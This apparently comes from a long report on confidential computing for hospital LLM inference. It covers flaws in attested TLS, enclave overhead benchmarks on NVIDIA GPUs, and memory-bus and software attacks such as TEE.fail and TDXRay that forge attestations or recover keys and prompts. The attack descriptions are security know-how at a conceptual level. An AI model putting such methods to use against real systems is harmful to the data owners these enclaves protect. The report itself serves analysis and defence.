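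All seven allow relay attacks, but what the attacker needs varies. If the report data holds only the client's TLS nonce, the attacker forwards that nonce to a genuine enclave and passes the evidence back. If it holds the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake. The private key might leak through a bug in the program, or because something outside the enclave supplied it at startup. The analysis assumes the attacker has this key, so the failure of Contrast's method in the table does not mean that an attacker on the network can break it without the key.

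Level 3 is difficult to reach during the handshake because the enclave has to produce the evidence before the application key exists. That key depends on all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, including the message that carries the evidence. The researchers propose a method that reaches level 2, and write that level 3 "may not be possible" during the handshake without further assumptions. They recommend attestation after the handshake, when both sides already have the key. They believe this can reach level 3, though that claim is weaker than their proofs against the seven methods.

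### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists only Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing on shared data, as affected, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a transient execution attack, which exploits work a processor does speculatively and then discards. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. Press coverage that July gave the impression that the CVE covers the whole field. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register, did not distinguish between the diversion and relay findings and mentioned the CVE alongside Meta's service and Contrast.

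The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity. According to the OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) entry, this score assumes local access and a highly complex attack. Sardar and colleagues compare it with the scores of several hardware attacks on enclaves, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because TEE.fail has no CVE and so no score, and because an attacker might use a hardware attack to get the TLS key.

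The technical findings have better support. The researchers published their ProVerif models, and they report that several IETF participants reproduced the results, some using their own models. Vendors also accepted the findings.

### How the vendors replied

*TLS and TEEs*, a detailed response by Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how their client sends a random 64-byte nonce and the enclave generates a new TLS key pair for each connection. The enclave then hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result in the report data. The developers accept that this does not bind the evidence to the TLS session. They say the protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the enclave, but acknowledge that a design should not rest on that single assumption. They planned to adopt the researchers' level 2 method and then explore attestation after the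 handshake. In August, Cocos AI published two further advisories, each with a severity of 9.1.

Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks in July and a critical one in August. Its engineer Markus Rudy found the flaw described in the August advisory, as did Sardar and Songbo Bu independently. Privasys, another vendor, published seven advisories in September and switched two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its prototype.

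According to Sardar and colleagues, Meta changed its specification to use the attestation nonce and the server's public key. They still list it as vulnerable, along with Contrast. But by their account of the attacks, the change makes a relay harder, because forwarding a nonce is no longer enough. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's service earlier and did not find the relay attack. Sardar (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* that the audit used no formal methods.

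Van Lare (2026), writing for Anjuna, a competitor that sells enclave software, draws a more reassuring conclusion in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. Van Lare stresses that the researchers broke a protocol and not the hardware. Anjuna's alternative is to attest each enclave first, give it a shared secret, and use the secret to authenticate later connections. Van Lare argues that an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret because it could not attest. But in a diversion attack the impostor can attest, so the service that hands out the secret must still identify the machine and deliver the secret to it securely, which raises the binding problem again at an earlier stage.

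### The IETF's SEAT group

The IETF formed the SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group to standardise attested TLS. Its charter, in the IETF announcement, requires the protocol to bind evidence to the TLS connection and to allow fresh evidence for each connection. The charter also requires the group to work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification. Sardar, who argued for creating the group, describes it as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

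The group had not settled the main dispute by September 2026. According to minutes of its November 2025 meeting, on the IETF's *SEAT* page, an IETF area director said that nothing was excluded yet, including attestation during the handshake. The older draft for the TLS group was withdrawn in July 2026, but a successor continues its approach and adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues concede that the second attestation may stop relay attacks, but argue that the first then adds complexity for no benefit. A rival draft attests only after the handshake. In September, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed neither protocol as adopted. The only adopted document it listed was on use cases and security goals.

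Other researchers have proceeded without a standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which binds attestation to the state of the current connection at the receiving end and keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity. It works with existing applications, TLS libraries and certificates. Its designers measured its speed on a confidential virtual machine from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon.

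### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the properties the analyst specified. For example, the analysis of diversion attacks led to a corrected protocol, but relay attacks still worked against it. The relay models cover only connections where just the server proves its identity, and they leave out handshakes that start from a key the two sides already share.

The formal models assume that the hardware and its manufacturer are trustworthy. A protocol proved secure under this assumption could therefore still accept false evidence from the manufacturer, or from an attacker who exploits a processor flaw or extracts an attestation key.

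Symbolic proofs also assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key. Intel signs TDX quotes with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, on the P-256 curve. AMD signs SEV-SNP reports with ECDSA on the larger P-384 curve, and the certificates above the signing key use 4,096-bit RSA. NVIDIA's GPUs also sign with ECDSA on P-384.

Real software can also differ from the model. Cocos AI's client turns off the standard certificate check and relies on its own code, so a bug in that code could leave a connection unverified. Keys may also be easier to guess than the model assumes. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault that could cause AMD's Zen 5 processors to return poorly randomised numbers while reporting success. They do not claim that it compromised any attested TLS product, but a program that generated its TLS key from such numbers could still produce valid evidence even if the key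 were predictable.

None of these proofs covers what the program does with the notes after decrypting them. Even a perfectly bound connection could deliver them to a copy of vLLM with the flaw that sent one user's answer to another.

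## Benchmarks of what enclave protection costs

A model runs more slowly inside an enclave, so a hospital that uses an enclave needs more machine time to process the same number of notes. Researchers measure the slowdown by running the same model on the same kind of hardware with protection on and off. Most compare throughput, the number of tokens or requests the machine completes per second. Many also measure the two delays users notice, the wait for the first token and the time between later tokens.

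Published figures for the performance overhead of enclaves range from about 1% to over 40%. Most of the variation comes from differences in serving software and workload, and some comes from calculating the percentage against different baselines. Several of those measuring the overhead also have a commercial interest in a low figure. NVIDIA advertises 98% of unprotected performance, and the two most detailed studies of its Blackwell GPUs come from companies that sell services running in enclaves.

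### Eight B200s with protection on and off

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential AI, ran the most closely controlled comparison. They used one machine with eight B200 GPUs and kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same in each pair of runs. They changed only the protection, switching the virtual machine to Intel TDX and the GPUs to confidential mode. This rules out differences between machines as an explanation for the results, but because both protections were switched together, the comparison cannot separate the processor's share of the overhead from the GPUs'.

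| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | Under 1% of throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 1.5% of throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% of throughput, in two sessions |
| Serving Qwen3-8B, stock software | 1 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Training models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11–13% more time per step |

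They summarise the overhead as 1–3% for well-configured serving, 30–40% for stock settings and 10–13% for training. The MiniMax figures are medians of five runs. Most of the other serving figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Overhead in the same eight-GPU MiniMax test was 1.1% in one series of single runs and 4.8% in another, so small differences between configurations mean little.

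Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to a fixed delay on each command sent to the GPU and added time for encrypted traffic between GPUs. The GPU's arithmetic slows down very little. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by the university researchers Yang, Sonji and Jog, reports the same pattern on an H100. Calculations took only 0.48% longer, while copies between the processor and the GPU took 5.8 times as long on average.

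### The charge on each command

Generating a single token can require the processor to send hundreds of commands to the GPU, each of which starts one small piece of work. On a B200, confidential mode increased the time to send one command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

Asad and Grunseid then wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation without any serving software around it. Each step sends about 181 commands. With protection on, the step took 6,358 microseconds instead of 2,644, or 2.41 times as long. The charge per command accounts for a little over half of the difference:

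- Added time: 6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 microseconds, or about 3.7 milliseconds
- Charge on commands: 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds

The paper does not account for the other 1.5 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to the commands, which would require each command to add about 20 microseconds on average. They call 12 microseconds "a floor" because the delay per command rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs formed one protected group. But the test program ran on a single GPU, and 181 commands at 31 microseconds each would add more than the entire slowdown.

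Another Blackwell study suggests that the overhead depends on how a program sends its commands. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested eight B300s for Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves. With protection on, a command took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4 when the program sent many in a row, and 55 instead of 14 when it waited for each result. The overhead doubled when they added a second Blackwell GPU, which did not happen on Hopper, and they could not explain the increase.

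Most of this slowdown can be avoided by recording the sequence of GPU commands as a CUDA graph, which the processor can replay with a single command. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step as one graph, it took 2,589 microseconds with protection and 2,500 without, so the slowdown fell from 2.41 times to 1.04.

Real serving programs rarely achieve this. vLLM splits its recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and still sends about 185 commands per step. On one B200 with eight requests in progress, protection lengthened vLLM's step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The formula predicts 2.2 of the 2.28 milliseconds added, so it fits vLLM better than the test program. The added time matters less on a busy server, because each step does more work with about the same number of commands.

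### Waiting for each token to come back

Stock software loses even more time at the end of each step, when the GPU has to send the token it has chosen back to the CPU. Ordinarily the serving program starts this copy and prepares the next step while the copy finishes. In confidential mode the copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the program has to wait until it arrives. The GPU sits idle during this wait, even though the copy is only a few bytes.

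This is the main reason for the 34–39% loss on Qwen3-8B. With 64 requests in progress, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. The GPU also drew less power because it was doing less work. An operator would need about 64% more GPUs to make up for a 39% loss.

The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread so the main program can continue. Asad and Grunseid say this cuts the single-GPU overhead from 35–39% to under 1%, but those two figures come from different models. The second model was nine times larger, and its longer steps would hide more of a fixed delay. Their measurement of time per token is better evidence. The change cut it from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

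Verma and Drean found a similar difference in slowdown between serving programs. TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, in versions that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, added about 1% to the time between tokens. Unadapted vLLM added about 30% on a busy server and over 100% on a quiet one. An existing program may therefore slow down considerably if customers move it into a confidential virtual machine unchanged.

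### Traffic between GPUs

Software changes cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting the links between Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth by 11–18% for direct copies. They reported a loss of about 10% for operations that combine results from several GPUs, but their figures for the most common of these (156 gigabytes per second with encryption and 185 without) give a loss of 16%. Short messages slowed the most, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

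How much of this a customer notices depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several GPUs, which then combine their partial results. During prefill, they exchange results for the whole prompt at once and have to wait for the link. During decode, they exchange results for only one new token per request, and most of the delay overlaps with other work. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, protection reduced throughput by 14.4% for 256-token answers but only about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

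A hospital that summarizes long notes would therefore see overhead near the high end. In a test on four GPUs with 256-token answers, overhead rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Over the same range, overhead fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for a different model, Qwen3.5-397B, running on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism in its attention layers. The two tests are only loosely comparable, but they support the advice to avoid splitting a model more finely than necessary. MiniMax-M2.7 kept 94% of its eight-GPU throughput on four GPUs, with about half the protection overhead.

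Encryption may not cause all of the delay. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took 10–15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9–13 microseconds longer on Hopper, even though Hopper leaves these links in plain text. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware does some fixed work before each exchange. If they are right, NVIDIA might be able to reduce a delay that Asad and Grunseid treat as a limit of the hardware.

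### Training

Training keeps the GPUs busy with long calculations, which helps to hide the delay that protection adds to commands, but the GPUs also have to share their results at every step. Asad and Grunseid found that protection lengthened a step for the 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 seconds to 15.8, or about 13%. When they switched to FP8, a more compact number format meant to speed up training, protection added 24%. The calculations took less time but the GPUs exchanged as much data as before, so the exchanges made up a larger share of each step.

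Verma and Drean measured larger throughput losses. Throughput fell 21% when they retrained all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, and 18% when they did the same with Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the losses were about 30% and 32%. LoRA reduces the arithmetic but not the coordination around it. The two Blackwell studies used different models and training software, and Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once, so neither range is a reliable estimate for a new project.

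The earlier *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with enclave protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019. In this set-up, the GPUs pass their results around a ring, encrypting and decrypting at each hop, so a step with *n* GPUs and *k* exchanges takes 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1) cryptographic operations. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges per step, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Grouping the results into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times.

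However, this was an emulation. NVIDIA had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines to run on the GPUs. Their results came within 16% of those from a real H100, but that check used a single GPU and so could not cover GPU-to-GPU traffic. The measurements on real Blackwell hardware suggest that the emulation greatly overstated the overhead. The researchers' advice to send fewer, larger messages still fits the later evidence of a fixed overhead on each exchange.

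### Why results on Hopper GPUs disagree

For some time, the usual figure for the performance loss on Hopper GPUs was "below 7%". It comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* by Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), who tested three models on one GPU at a time and found that most typical queries lost less than 7%. The loss reached 8.84% on an H200. It was close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, but that model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, slow enough to hide almost any fixed overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) later measured a similar loss of 4–8% on an H100 rented from Azure.

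*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) found a larger penalty on single-GPU machines rented from Google Cloud. With requests sent at a fixed rate, the wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These waits probably reflect queueing more than the speed of a single request. Wang and colleagues sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, but in a separate test the unprotected GPU completed only 1.54 per second with 100 in progress. The paper labels the fixed-rate times in seconds, which would put the average wait at almost five minutes even without protection. In an overloaded queue, even a modest loss of throughput makes requests wait longer.

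Wang and colleagues' test with a fixed number of requests in progress is more useful for planning. With protection on, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, while without protection throughput kept rising until about 40. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. They did not profile the GPU or name the serving program, so it is unclear how much of the loss better software would recover.

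Enclave protection also slows platforms that share one GPU between several models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that served three models but held only one at a time. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection. Once a model had loaded, the GPU processed requests at the same speed with or without protection, so the difference came from moving weights through the encrypted path. With a 40-second deadline, the protected machine answered about 50% of requests in time and the unprotected one about 70%. With 80 seconds, both answered over 90%. A hospital whose model stays loaded on its own GPU would avoid nearly all of this slowdown.

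Part of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from how they calculate the loss. The result "45–70% higher without protection" is relative to the protected throughput, and equals a loss of 31–41% relative to the unprotected machine. Wang and colleagues also divide by the protected throughput. Schambach and colleagues appear to do the same. They report a throughput overhead of 35.0–62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, but the time between tokens rose by only 35.2–73.9%. Losing 62.8% of the unprotected throughput would have increased it by about 170%. The table converts these results to a single scale.

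| Study | GPU and workload | Published throughput figure | Loss against the unprotected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H200, one request at a time | Up to 8.84% | Up to 8.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, fixed request rate | 17.7% and 21.1% | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, 1 to 64 requests at a time | 35.0–62.8% | Probably 26–39% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, three models taking turns | 45–70% | 31–41% |
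| Asad and Grunseid | B200, stock SGLang | 34–39% | 34–39% |

Software and load may explain the remaining differences. Schambach and colleagues used version 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM, for example, while the 1% result on Blackwell came from a version 1.3 release candidate that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode. They also measured the highest overhead with few requests at a time, when each step does the least work.

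### Enclaves without a GPU

A small model can run on the processor alone, which avoids the encrypted path to the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel processors, with hardware and other support from Intel. On a single processor, SGX added about 5–6% overhead and TDX about 6–11%, compared with running directly on the machine. Part of the TDX overhead, 2–5%, comes from using any virtual machine, which most cloud customers already do.

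The overhead rose to 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX when the model used two processors, because data passing between them needs encryption and the enclave software also placed data in the wrong processor's memory. This affects larger models such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which did not fit in one processor's memory. On two processors, it took longer than the target of 200 milliseconds per token, roughly the speed at which people read.

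Chrapek and colleagues also compared prices, using Google Cloud's rates for spare capacity. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per million tokens as a processor-only enclave when requests came one at a time. The processor-only enclave was no longer cheaper with 128 simultaneous requests or with longer prompts. Processor-only enclaves may therefore suit a clinic that sends short, occasional requests to a small model, but not a busy service.

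### Start-up, traffic between machines and security

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or to attest. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for attestation, but they ran the verifier on the same machine and stored Intel's certificates there in advance, so the figure excludes network delays. Startup and attestation delays would hardly affect a service that runs for weeks, but they might affect one that starts a new machine for each burst of requests, especially as each new machine would also have to load the weights through the encrypted path.

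Traffic between machines is a larger omission. Every GPU test described here used a single machine, so none measured the effect of routing traffic between machines through their processors, as confidential mode requires in larger training runs. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which confidential GPU machines exchanged data at 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. If newer systems have a similar gap, the 10–13% overhead of training on eight GPUs would be a poor estimate of the overhead on hundreds.

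None of the benchmarks tests whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot off, and Schambach and colleagues skipped some attestation checks, so their figures do not come from fully secured machines.

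## Laboratory attacks on enclaves

In 2025, two teams broke enclaves on Intel and AMD servers in three experiments that used devices on the memory bus. One of the teams recovered keys that Intel's attestation relies on. In 2026, another team used only software on the host to recover prompts from an enclave. Each result depends on the attacker's access and the hardware tested.

### How deterministic encryption leaks secrets

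Intel's server chips encrypt main memory with AES-XTS, a standard method that mixes the memory address into the encryption. The method is deterministic, so under one key, the same plaintext at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory bus cannot decrypt the data but can see when a value repeats at an address.

Suppose the hospital's program writes each patient's test result to the same address, using 0 for negative and 1 for positive. At that address, 0 encrypts to K7 and 1 to Q2.

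| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On the bus | K7 | Q2 | Q2 | K7 | K7 | K7 | Q2 | K7 |

The observer sees only the bottom row, which has two possible readings. An observer who knows that the first patient tested negative can infer that K7 means 0 and work out the other seven results. Probabilistic encryption would add a fresh random value each time and produce eight unrelated ciphertexts.

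Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, so the observer learns nothing until a whole block repeats, which rarely happens in patient notes. Cryptographic programs are more exposed, because a signing calculation repeatedly uses values from a small, predictable set, and the secret key determines which value it uses each time. An observer who can match ciphertexts to those values can work out the key. Intel (2025) describes this as building a ciphertext-to-plaintext dictionary from "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. Making the program take the same time for every key doesn't help, because the repeated values still cross the bus.

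*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls deterministic encryption a step back from the older version of SGX on personal computers. Intel made the change to raise the memory an enclave could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. The newer server designs also dropped protections against altering memory or replaying old contents.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Attacks on the memory bus predate these experiments. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an observer could learn a program's access patterns from memory addresses, which travel unencrypted. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves often dismissed such attacks as too expensive to matter.

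WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published in September 2025, lowered the cost of an attack below $1,000. Their interposer read memory traffic without changing it. They used it on an Intel server with DDR4, an older generation of memory, and extracted an SGX attestation key. They told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code outside the enclave's protection.

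Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same place, a trick called aliasing. A request for an address the attacker was allowed to use then reached the enclave's data. According to Intel, this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The WireTap researchers describe the two attacks as complementary, with theirs mainly breaching confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaching integrity. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000.

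In TEE.fail (October 2025), Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5, the current generation of server memory, and tested both Intel and AMD processors. As in WireTap, they read data without altering it, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel to influence where the enclave's secrets sit in memory and when the enclave uses them.

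| Attack | Hardware tested | What the device did | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Read ciphertext | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, DDR4 | Redirected memory requests | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Read ciphertext | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from programs in enclaves |

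On Intel machines, an Intel-signed enclave holds a key that certifies the machine's attestation key. Chuang and colleagues recovered this certifying key by watching a single signing operation. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any statement about any software. The machine they attacked was fully patched, and the forged attestations passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

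On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, because earlier software attacks had exploited the same kind of repetition in the ciphertext. The feature doesn't hide ciphertext from a device on the memory bus. The result shows that AMD's memory encryption leaks information, but it is narrower than the Intel result because an application's signing key cannot be used to forge AMD's attestations.

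Chuang and colleagues also tested their attack on real software. They extracted a private key directly from an enclave belonging to the blockchain service Secret Network and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data. They did not use the machine's attestation keys, so better protection for those keys would not have stopped them.

### How a forged processor attestation defeats the GPU check

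Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's confidential mode by forging the processor's attestation, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. This worked because the GPU's own attestation does not establish which computer the GPU is in.

Suppose a model owner's key broker requires attestations from both the processor and the GPU before it releases the key to the weights. The attacker runs an ordinary virtual machine with readable memory and forges a processor attestation that identifies it as an enclave running the approved software. For the GPU check, the attacker presents a genuine report from a confidential GPU in a different computer. Both checks pass because NVIDIA's signature is valid and the measurements match. The broker then sends the key to the virtual machine, where the attacker can read it.

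The measured software in the virtual machine normally prevents this by requesting the GPU's report itself, over a connection it has set up with that GPU. But once the processor's attestation is false, nobody can assume that this software is running.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the substitution against dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. They ran two applications, a notebook host and a front end for a language model, without any enclave protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. The same method would expose a hospital's prompts if the hospital's client accepted the forged evidence. The attacker's machine could be anywhere, as in the diversion attacks on attested TLS.

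### The chipmakers' reply

Intel and AMD both replied that their enclaves' protections do not cover physical attacks on the memory bus. Intel said it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and that it did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors but keeps the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations and cites a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper that excludes physical attacks.

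The reply is accurate about the fine print but fits poorly with how the industry describes enclaves. In a technical paper revised in April 2026, Intel (2026) defines TDX as protecting virtual machines from the hypervisor, the host operating system and the "cloud administrator". The Confidential Computing Consortium and NVIDIA also say an enclave should resist attacks on the memory bus.

Intel's definition is defensible if "administrator" means someone who logs in remotely, since that person cannot attach a device to a memory module. But TEE.fail needs control of the kernel and the ability to open the server, and the cloud company employs people with each kind of access. Enclaves therefore protect the hospital from a bus attack by a lone administrator or a remote intruder, but not from one by an operator that decides to read the notes.

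The importance of these attacks depends on who operates the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The engineer argues that the attack would still be hard to hide at a large cloud company, where several people would have to get the equipment past guards and onto a live machine, but not for an operator with a few servers in a private room. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary at all. Glaze thinks enclaves are useful because they make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

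### Fixes and newer hardware

Chuang and colleagues expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel has told them that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. Some protections address parts of the problem.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which stores a short authentication code with each line of memory, calculated from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key. Data that an attacker changes or moves to another address fails the check, so Intel recommends the mode against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It does not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read memory. Intel lists no counter or version number among the code's inputs, so an old line put back at its original address would apparently still pass. The mode also takes space from the memory's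 error correction, which makes the machine less reliable.

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system encrypts every bus, but the encryption must also make repeated data look different each time. Intel and AMD had encrypted their memory too, and TEE.fail still read it.

Other proposals try to prove where the machine is instead of changing the encryption. *Proof of Cloud (2025)* points out that a standard attestation does not tell the end user which company hosts the enclave, so the user cannot judge its physical security. The paper proposes requiring machines to prove their location as well. Intel has designed a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual engineer reports that the tools for it had not shipped. Customers can also keep a list of individual processors they trust and refuse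 all others, and Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services are adopting such measures.

These checks would stop an attacker who forges attestations on a computer at home, but not the operator of an approved data centre. A hospital that relies on the checks is trusting the cloud company's guards and staff, so enclaves make it less independent of the operator than they were supposed to.

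### Tests of confidential GPU mode

Gu and colleagues tested confidential mode on an H100 in a server with AMD processors and found that it blocks most of what the host could otherwise see. When they read the GPU's control registers from the host, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. They asked NVIDIA to explain why those fields need to remain visible.

Communication between the processor and the GPU was less well protected. The driver encrypts the contents of the management commands it sends to the GPU's control processor, but leaves most of the accompanying metadata unencrypted in memory that the host can read and change. A malicious host could follow the progress of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. Commands to erase GPU memory before reuse are signed but not encrypted, and the signal that erasure is complete is unprotected. In a sample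 of 4,394 memory transfers through the control processor, large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal their size.

None of this exposed a prompt or a model's weights, but Gu and colleagues could not examine the path that carries them because it runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. They could only describe what NVIDIA would need to encrypt there. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and reducing the timing differences.

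Other recent attacks target GPUs more generally. *PAGE404 (2026)* exploits the way newer systems such as NVIDIA's Grace Hopper move memory pages between processor and GPU. It lets one tenant spy on another in a separate partition of the same GPU, and infer what a tenant is doing on the processor alone. Computer scientists at the University of Toronto developed GPUBreach, which corrupts a GPU's records of where it stores data and then lets the attacker read or change anything in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues observe that attacks on GPU hardware typically assume that attacker and victim share direct access to the GPU. A hospital that has whole GPUs to itself is therefore less exposed to these attacks, unless an attacker first gets inside its virtual machine.

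### Software attacks on the processor's enclave

A cloud operator can learn something about an enclave without a device on the bus, because the host still schedules the virtual machine, manages its memory and shares the processor's caches with it. Much of the early work on TDX concerned single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the enclave after every instruction and observes the effects. Google (2023) covered the defences against single-stepping in a security review of TDX, and *TDXdown* examined Intel's countermeasure in 2024. Intel then released an improved countermeasure that stopped all known single-stepping attacks, but *TDXploit* revived them in 2025 with an accuracy above 99.99%.

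*Telescope* uses a performance counter on the other hardware thread of a shared processor core. It recovered an RSA private key from a TDX virtual machine almost without error, and leaked the machine's memory at 52.6 bits per second. At that rate, an attacker who knew where to look would need about five seconds for a 256-bit key and under eight minutes for a 3,000-character patient note. Copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take nearly 700 years, so a leak this slow threatens weights mainly by exposing the key that decrypts them.

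BadAML, an attack the Ritual engineer describes, exploits the tables that a host gives a virtual machine at startup to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to all of the machine's memory, including the encrypted part. The enclave company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD SEV-SNP. A measurement that covers the tables would reveal tampering, but some configurations don't measure them.

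Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on flaws in SEV-SNP and four on TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. Chipmakers can correct many such flaws with firmware or microcode updates, but they cannot fix the deterministic encryption in existing chips this way. They can also find some of these flaws before attackers do. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration (2026)* describes a review of TDX 1.5 in which reviewers used Google's Gemini models to search the code for vulnerabilities and tested exploits on production hardware.

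### Reading prompts from the tokenizer

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovered the text of prompts, assuming an attacker who controls the hypervisor but has no physical access. This is the position of an ordinary cloud administrator and the case TDX is meant to cover.

Each word fragment has a fixed place in the tokenizer's lookup table, so an attacker who can see which places the tokenizer reads can work out the words. The host can combine TDX's own memory-management functions with cache timing to tell which 64-byte piece of memory the enclave touched, even though it cannot read the contents. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights. Moving the rest of the model to a confidential GPU does not prevent the attack, because tokenization normally happens on the CPU.

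Hornetz and colleagues tested 500 single-sentence questions on two small models, and observed each question only once.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original text | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with less than half the text correct | 26 | 14 |

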